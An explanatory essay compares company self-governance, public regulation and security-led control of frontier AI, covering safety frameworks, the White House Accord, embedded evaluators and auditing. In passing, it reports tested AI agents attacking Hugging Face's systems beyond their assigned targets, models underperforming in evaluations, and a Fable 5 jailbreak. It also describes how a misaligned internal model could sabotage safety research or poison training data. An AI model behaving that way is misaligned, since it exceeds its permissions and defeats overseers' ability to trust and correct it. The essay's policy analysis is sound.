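# Who should oversee frontier AI: the companies, the public or the security services

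## What frontier AI oversight covers and what rights an overseer can hold

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A few firms train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These frontier developers test their own models, decide when to release them and know more than anyone else about how the models behave.

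Oversight means putting some check on those decisions. People disagree about whether the companies themselves, bodies that represent the public, or national-security agencies should do the checking. They also use "oversight" for everything from reading a company's report to ordering the company to switch off a model, so this section sets out what there is to check and what an overseer could do on finding a problem.

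### Where the frontier begins

Frontier AI has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the competing criteria: how a model compares with its rivals, how dangerous its capabilities are, how much computing power was used to train it, or some mixture of these. Computing power appeals to regulators because a company knows roughly how big a training run will be before it starts, so size can trigger a check in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a regime, in which developers report any run larger than all earlier ones (a mark it then put at 10^26 arithmetic operations) and independent evaluators test the resulting model. But training size is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computing power each time it answers, as the *International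 AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and a threshold on training may miss that improvement entirely.

Definitions by capability avoid the problem. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a committee of Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign experts, sets no fixed threshold and lets the boundary shift with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This second definition tracks danger better than computing power does, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and a model can drop out of scope a year later without having become any safer.

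A legislator can also base the threshold on something other than the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), on cost, on the model's test results, and on impact (such as how many commercial users depend on the model). The choice matters because a twenty-person firm with a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities would escape a rule based on headcount but be covered by one based on test results.

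Brundage and colleagues define a frontier developer as a firm that trains frontier models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, for instance by training it further or adding new tools. The definition excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. They draw the line there because developers control the basic capabilities and behaviour of the models that everyone downstream uses.

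### The decisions an overseer could check

The earliest decision that oversight can cover is whether to start or continue a training run. Some companies have written conditions for this into their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a model reaches. In the versions tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI and Meta each had a top risk tier, labelled "critical", at which the company would halt development.

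Oversight also covers use inside the company, which outsiders tend to forget because customers don't see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do privileged work for their own developer: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining infrastructure. If such a model were misaligned or compromised, it could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the data that trains its successor. This can happen before the model is released, or even if it never is.

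Release, the decision most people have in mind, includes choosing who may use a model as well as whether to release it at all. Naver, the South Korean internet company, either opens systems in its middle tier of risk to authorised users only or withholds them until it has added safeguards. The last decision is how to respond when something goes wrong. The World Internet Conference wants developers to keep several options open, including human takeover, reduced functionality, a return to an earlier version and complete shutdown. This became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

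An overseer who gets involved only when a model is released may be too late to influence the decision. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make it all but inevitable. Some decisions also can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and no later order can recall the copies.

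### Why outsiders depend on the company for facts

An AI regulator can buy access to a company's public product, but this is a poor substitute for seeing what the company sees. The leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything on sale. Developers also know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they never share much of this outside the company. Outsiders can't find it out by repeating the work, because the cost is too high. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at the recent rate of about 3.5 times a year.

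A regulator has to know that an internal system exists before it can decide whether its rules cover that system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, so they depend on what companies choose to disclose. Companies' promises to disclose can also be noncommittal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% for sharing information with governments and other developers, because the relevant passages relied on phrases like "may" and "aim to".

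Companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy, because a detailed account of a safeguard also helps people who want to get round it. They also know less about their own models than their position suggests. Researchers often can't explain why a model produces a given output, test results predict real-world behaviour poorly, and experiments have shown models underperforming during evaluations. So if a developer disclosed everything it knew, the regulator would know as much as the company, but both would still have an incomplete picture of the model.

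### What there is to know

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to sort the information developers hold into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Later work has added a good deal on internal use and automated research. The table groups the main items into six categories and gives the kind of objection a company might raise to sharing each.

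| Kind of information | What an overseer would want to know | Why a company might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Results on dangerous skills such as cyberattack or weapons development; how internal models differ from public ones | Rivals learn its research strategy and may speed up |
| Safeguard tests | Whether anyone has tried to defeat the filters and monitors, and what happened | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details |
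| Incidents | Harms and near misses, their causes and the company's response | Embarrassment and legal exposure |
| Internal use | Which tasks models do, how long they run without human steering, how much of their work a human reviews | Rivals learn its working methods; regulators may dislike what they see |
| Security | How well the company protects model weights from theft and tampering, and who has access | The answer is a guide for thieves |
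| Share of AI research done by AI | How staff spend their time, how computing power is split, which important decisions AI systems make | Commercial secrecy |

The last row concerns the share of AI research that is automated. AI systems can take over parts of each step, from choosing ideas and designing experiments to running them and analysing the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) care about this share chiefly because it affects human control. They define oversight as the extent to which a person or organisation understands the research process and exercises informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the oversight the research needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow or widen this gap. AI tools can catch errors that people miss, and every step an AI agent takes can be logged. But agents also produce far more work for people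 to review, and researchers who no longer write the code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it.

No single number captures this, so Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics to be read together. If a company lets AI systems make more of its high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in their work, the combination should worry an overseer more than either change alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises two fair objections. First, nobody has said what value of a metric would mean too much risk. Second, the figures Anthropic has published so far cover productivity, AI's role in development and the company's ability to intervene in what agents do, but not whether staff still understand the work. Chan and colleagues treat that understanding as half of oversight, and it is probably the harder half to measure.

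### Four rights

Suppose an overseer wants some of this information and wants to be able to do something about it. It could hold any of four rights:

1. The right to be told. The company must report specified facts by a specified time.
2. The right to inspect. The overseer may look for itself, by testing models, reading internal records and questioning staff.
3. The right to stop. The overseer may block, delay or reverse the training, internal use or release of a model.
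4. The right to punish. The overseer may impose a cost afterwards, such as a fine or liability for damage.

The first two are information rights, which differ in who picks the evidence. A company that reports its own test results chooses the tests and describes the conditions, and Brundage and colleagues note that published material rarely gives readers enough information to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. An inspector can check this directly, but needs to examine more than the model. The inspector also needs to know how the company trained it, where the computing power goes, how the company makes safety decisions and what its staff say in interviews.

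Unlike the other rights, the right to stop moves a decision out of the company's hands. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find that different parties hold them with no structure to connect them. They treat anyone's authority to stop as an unproven claim until the stop has been used, or at least tried out with independent observers present.

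Punishment comes last because it makes the other three enforceable. A company that can ignore a reporting duty or a stop order without penalty will be tempted to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a record showing who made a decision makes that person answerable, but that accountability exists only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. The ranking is rough, because a fine that a company earns back in a week constrains it much less than an order to halt a training run.

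An overseer with one of the stronger powers does not necessarily have the weaker ones, and the ability to inspect does not bring any ability to intervene. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and together with its American counterpart it has found safety problems that developers then fixed. But it has no right to inspect models and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. It also cannot order a fix or hold back a release, so the effect of its findings depends on the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could order fixes and hold back releases, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary arrangement without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment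 Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Three models, and a way to compare proposals

Under self-governance, the companies write and apply the rules, individually or together. The argument for it is that they know the most and can act the fastest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed voluntarily on 29 September 2026, relies heavily on this model.

Public representation gives the rights to legislatures or civilian regulators, which answer to the public, or to citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot. Supporters argue that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and that a company competing for customers has too little reason to consider the harm it may do to everyone else.

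Under security-led control, defence and intelligence agencies hold the information about frontier AI and the power to stop it. Supporters argue that some AI capabilities amount to weapons and that rival states will try to steal them. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will move towards this kind of control step by step as these worries grow, without taking the companies over outright.

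Almost no one proposes that the companies, the public or the security services oversee frontier AI alone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, with threats to national security and public safety at the top of the list. RAND's options for securing frontier AI include an industry consortium that certifies its members and self-regulation in which the government shares intelligence with the companies. The World Internet Conference would divide responsibility according to who actually controls the systems, has the information and is able to respond. That is sensible, but today it would leave most of the responsibility with the companies, because they have the information. A different division would first require giving others that information.

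Labels are therefore a poor way to compare proposals. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a better way, comparing five American proposals on three questions. Which risks matter, and who should have primary oversight? Who gets the tasks, and can they do them? Would the tools achieve the proposal's aims? The paper defines oversight as maintaining shared infrastructure, running the regulatory effort and enforcing it against those who don't comply. This is much closer to the rights to stop and punish than Chan and colleagues' definition is.

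Four of the five proposals gave government the main role in oversight, and only OpenAI's, from 2023, gave it to industry. Classifying them took some judgement. SB-1047, a proposed California law, would have made developers liable for damage unless they followed safety protocols, while the state received their reports and enforced the rules. Narayanan and colleagues classified it as government-led because the state would have done most of the oversight.

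Many proposals look weakest on the second question. Four of the five assumed that government has the technical talent for work such as setting standards, and four assumed a working industry of outside auditors. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that this industry fully exists. Company plans have the same weakness. OpenAI's plan gave part of the work to its Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded.

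The same plan has a gap on the third question, because it concentrated on decisions about deployment and offered less on earlier decisions about training. If the danger comes from a model that never leaves the company, a check at release will not catch it. There was little agreement across the five proposals on which techniques work, but all five assumed that developers, users and government would share information. Even the proposal that left industry in charge needed companies to share some with outsiders.

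CSET deliberately left out the question of when to act because the proposals seldom discussed it. Bad timing may only make a report outdated if the overseer has a right to be told, but if it has a right to stop a model, the weights can already be on other people's computers by the time it acts.

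## Self-governance by the AI companies

The case for self-governance starts with the fact that only the developer can act before anyone else knows a dangerous model exists. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) presents this case fairly before rejecting much of it. For anyone who worries most about an irreversible mistake, it makes sense to rely on the people who know the models best, will see the danger first and can respond before the capability spreads.

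Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Governments are also slow to reverse bad rules. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gives this as one reason to oppose laws on training techniques. His other reason is that developers would probably get round a ban by using a worse technique.

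Anthropic showed this kind of speed, which no legislature matches, in June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. But the company had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because the US government had meanwhile put the model under export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend it for all users.

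The remaining argument is that self-interest gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, because a disaster at one could bring regulation and public anger on all of them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents that were being tested attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

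This is probably the weakest part of the case. A company can want its rivals to be careful and still cut corners itself when caution would mean losing the lead. Amodei concedes in the same essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Wang objects separately that developers would hold "authority without consequence". A developer can judge whether a model is dangerous in general, but it doesn't know the contracts, local rules and commercial risks of every hospital or bank that uses the model, and it doesn't bear all the consequences when something goes wrong. Wang would accept strong developer controls on what frontier models can do, but would give the final say over particular uses to the organisations that answer for them.

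### Who argues for it

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of self-governance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that when the president signed the White House Accord, he called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In February, at the international AI summit in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already said he favoured regulating AI sector by sector. The summit's declaration endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasts with the heavy focus on safety at the 2023 summit in Britain.

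Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that companies needn't wait for legislation before starting. The investor David Sacks is more hostile to regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and have a reputation for long queues. Amodei replied, in part, that rules can apply only to cutting-edge models.

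Amodei fits awkwardly in this group because his company has done a good deal to build self-governance, but he doesn't think it is enough. According to The Decoder, he called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk. He sees voluntary rules as a first stage, while Trump seems to regard them as closer to the final arrangement.

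### From safety framework to boardroom

Self-governance begins with the safety framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies later published their own. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself onto other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level. If that level calls for safeguards the company doesn't yet have, it holds the model back until it has them.

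A capability threshold obliges a company to act on a test result. In May 2025 Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build bioweapons. That result triggered a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which no earlier Anthropic model had needed. A good threshold specifies in advance how much danger is too much, so that staff don't have to decide in the week before a launch.

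The next step is internal review. According to Wang's summary of Anthropic's policy, the company writes a risk report, executives approve or reject the decision, and in some cases outsiders review it too. So the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. It can also rewrite the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 was released, Obsolete found that the current policy set out high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised in the original. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published its revisions.

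The episode illustrates a drawback of letting companies revise their own rules quickly. This freedom is one of the main selling points of self-governance, but it also lets a company relax a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it. The obvious remedy is to have someone above the executives check their decisions. A committee of independent directors could do this, since directors are supposed to oversee management and don't have to meet its launch dates. However, they still have a duty to the company, which has a commercial interest in selling the model.

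### The White House Accord

The Accord combines these internal checks with an outside one in a single page, plus a page of signatures. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

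1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. These staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
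3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses the same controls, so that the company is not the only judge of its own work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and public companies already work this way, as National Law Review points out. A requirement to have controls and let someone test them may also stay useful longer than a law prescribing particular technical safeguards. That is a reasonable argument for the structure, but the signatories left too much out of it.

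The Accord has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. It does not require companies to publish audit reports, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. It names no auditor and sets no qualifications, independence standards or reporting requirements for one. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the Accord specifies no single method of testing. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. Of the four rights an overseer can hold, the auditor gets only the right to inspect, on terms the company negotiates. Nobody outside the company gains a right to be told anything, to stop a model or to punish a breach.

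Near the end of the text, the signatories conceded that it may make sense to codify the steps in law "over time". On 3 December 2026 they met members of the Super Intelligence Force, the new federal task force on AI, and the White House announced the results, which CNA lists. By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

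These dates make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so the first audits could start with no agreed minimum to measure against. An auditor hired early might help a company write better standards, but would then be checking work it had helped design.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop their own models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced a separate code of conduct for his company's in-house models two weeks earlier. No Chinese developer signed either, nor did Mistral of France or Cohere of Canada. Their absence matters for any promise of restraint, because a dangerous capability may be available elsewhere. Anthropic examined the software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify and found that Kimi K2.7,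 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify them too.

### Shared standards

The Accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum already existed for this purpose. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded it in July 2023 to support safety research and develop good practice together. The Forum is a membership organisation that depends on its members to adopt its recommendations, so an Infosecurity Magazine headline at the time overstated its role by calling it a body to "regulate AI".

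Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has made a more ambitious proposal for an industry-wide standards body. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026), the body would develop protocols for assessing frontier models. It would still be an industry body, but it would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security.

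The dispute over Fable 5 shows why companies might want common standards. The industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the jailbreak Amazon had found was minor. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. The government, with no common scale to consult, imposed export controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to powerful models for cyber defence.

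| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
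| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity.

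If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain. Amazon or the government could check this by giving the same task to weaker models. The main benefit of a shared scale is that people who disagree about a jailbreak can find out which part of it they disagree about. But the June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, or who decides when a developer and a government reach different answers. A developer whose product is about to come off the market has a conflict of interest in doing the scoring. Anthropic hopes the scale will become a basis for rules across the industry, and wants strong regulation to codify them.

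### Pacing and embedded evaluators

A severity scale helps companies respond to a problem they have found. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked them to go further and slow down. His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

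He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two of study before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

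His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to taking in evaluators, whatever its rivals did.

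The evaluators are there because a promise to go slowly is worthless if nobody can check it. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on its models' risks, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. An embedded evaluator can look at what the company left out, including how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but those supervisors work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

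Rivals responded within hours. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Keeping capabilities from the public would not address the risks of models that companies use internally.

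Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but distrusts Anthropic, which he notes is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

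Anthropic did follow through on the evaluators in October, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as still off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

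So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet the condition on publishing. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

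The negotiations suggest that companies won't give up this control easily. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open only recently. Some of the disputed information matters for safety, because evaluators can need facts that a company regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risks. And since Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, they might not invite a tough one back.

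### Would joint restraint break the law?

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the name xAI now uses) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and they want to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs argue customers get less for their money if the chief rivals in AI agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay.

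That evidence looks thin. Posting approval of an essay is very different from agreeing to delay a product, and Musk said research probably wouldn't slow. But the legal principle behind the suit is much stronger. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The US Supreme Court took much the same view in 1978, when it rejected a society of engineers' defense that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would produce unsafe buildings.

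The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't mind companies asking the government for regulation. Sacks also thinks companies should restrain themselves, and told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", though the plaintiffs claim such an agreement would be illegal. Slowing down alone is lawful, but in July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" against it.

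In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Mowshowitz calls an antitrust waiver the easiest first step. Altman thinks companies can begin without one, and he is probably right about part of the agenda, since sharing a jailbreak scale or warning each other about incidents doesn't stop firms from competing. But agreeing on a maximum rate of progress would restrict competition, and firms would almost certainly need the government to do it. Even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

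A waiver would reduce the companies' legal risk, but it wouldn't help the firms they leave out. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, described the large developers' request to bend competition rules as "a cartel by any other name". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry has some basis. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the major AI companies in early August 2026 to clear up confusion about frontier rules, and that smaller developers complained that the resulting rulebook was private. Small companies can't easily follow a standard they aren't allowed to read. Large companies might also choose safety requirements that their challengers can't afford.

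### Can anyone enforce a pledge?

A company that breaks the Accord faces no legal consequence under it. Supporters can reply that exposure is also a punishment. An evaluator with the right to publish can embarrass a company in front of its customers and investors, and a director who ignored a written warning would have to explain why after an accident. This argument holds for METR's arrangement with Anthropic but is weaker for the Accord, under which an auditor's report may never leave the company.

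American consumer law offers another possible route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It could try the same with safety claims. If a company told customers that an outside auditor checked its controls but had never hired one, the FTC would have a plausible case. The claim would be a false statement of fact, and a bank or hospital might well have bought the product because of it.

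Most of the Accord would be harder to use. Nobody has defined "robust" controls, so proving that a company lacks them is difficult. A company that merely aims to hold a board meeting by 31 January has not lied if it holds the meeting in March. A promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, or still claims to be keeping it after it has stopped. A company that drops a safeguard is therefore exposed to a deception claim if it does so quietly, but probably not if it publishes the weaker policy first. Anthropic defended its changed ASL-4 commitment by saying that it had revised the policy and posted the revisions, and that kind of defence would make a deception case difficult.

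The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. Crowell & Moring lists it among the regulators that are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force for a president who has told AI companies to police themselves. Even a successful case would usually end in an order about the company's future conduct, long after customers had started using the model. The threat of a case might also make pledges worse, since a company's lawyers can reduce the risk by keeping them vague.

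## Independent auditors and licensed verifiers

A government that distrusts AI companies' pledges but lacks the staff to test their models itself could license private firms to check them. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose this in *Regulatory Markets* to address two problems. The first is that legislators and regulators struggle to turn broad legal duties into technical requirements quickly. The second is that if they leave this job to industry bodies, private actors decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, a decision Hadfield and Clark think accountable public bodies should make. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme might regulate.

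### Regulatory markets

Under their proposal, the government first decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often banks approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private firms then apply for licences to act as regulators by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses and audits several of them. Every company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. That regulator can write the detailed requirements, monitor the company and penalise violations.

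Competition is supposed to make regulation cheaper and technically better. A private regulator of banks might win clients by writing software that samples transactions automatically, which takes up less of the banks' staff time. But it could win even more clients by being lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, relies on government oversight to prevent this. Every licensed regulator has to achieve outcomes set by the government, so regulators compete on things other than leniency.

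Regulatory markets work only if the government can see the outcomes that regulators achieve. It can count fraudulent transactions, so it would probably notice a lax bank regulator within months. For frontier AI, the most important outcome is that no catastrophe happens, and a lax regulator could go years without one, just as a strict regulator could. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the technical expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

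The proposal has a clearer advantage across borders. A private regulator could hold licences in many countries, and one country could accept tests carried out in another. Governments wouldn't have to agree on a global rulebook first.

The laws California and Illinois passed in 2026 are more modest, because they provide for auditors rather than private regulators. An auditor checks a company against rules somebody else wrote and can't penalise it.

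### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. An audit would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended behavior by the model, theft of the model or of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also cover the whole company, because a model that does well in tests can still be dangerous if the company's computers are insecure or its managers ignore warnings.

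How much an auditor can establish depends on access. Suppose a company claims that an automated monitor watches every AI agent working inside it, and that a person reviews each serious alert.

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor could establish about the claim |
|---|---|
| Published documents | The company made the claim and hasn't contradicted it elsewhere |
| The public product | Nothing, because the monitor watches only internal agents |
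| The internal models and the monitor | Whether the monitor catches bad behaviour that the auditor stages as a test |
| Logs | Whether the monitor was running on a sample of days, and how long alerts waited for review |
| Staff | Whether reviewers have time to read the alerts, and whether a manager ever told them to skip some |

Most outside assessments rely on published documents and public products, so they could say almost nothing about this claim.

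Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. Level 1 matches the best outside assessments done now, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and assesses the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, for both technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art, although audits at these levels could miss a determined deception.

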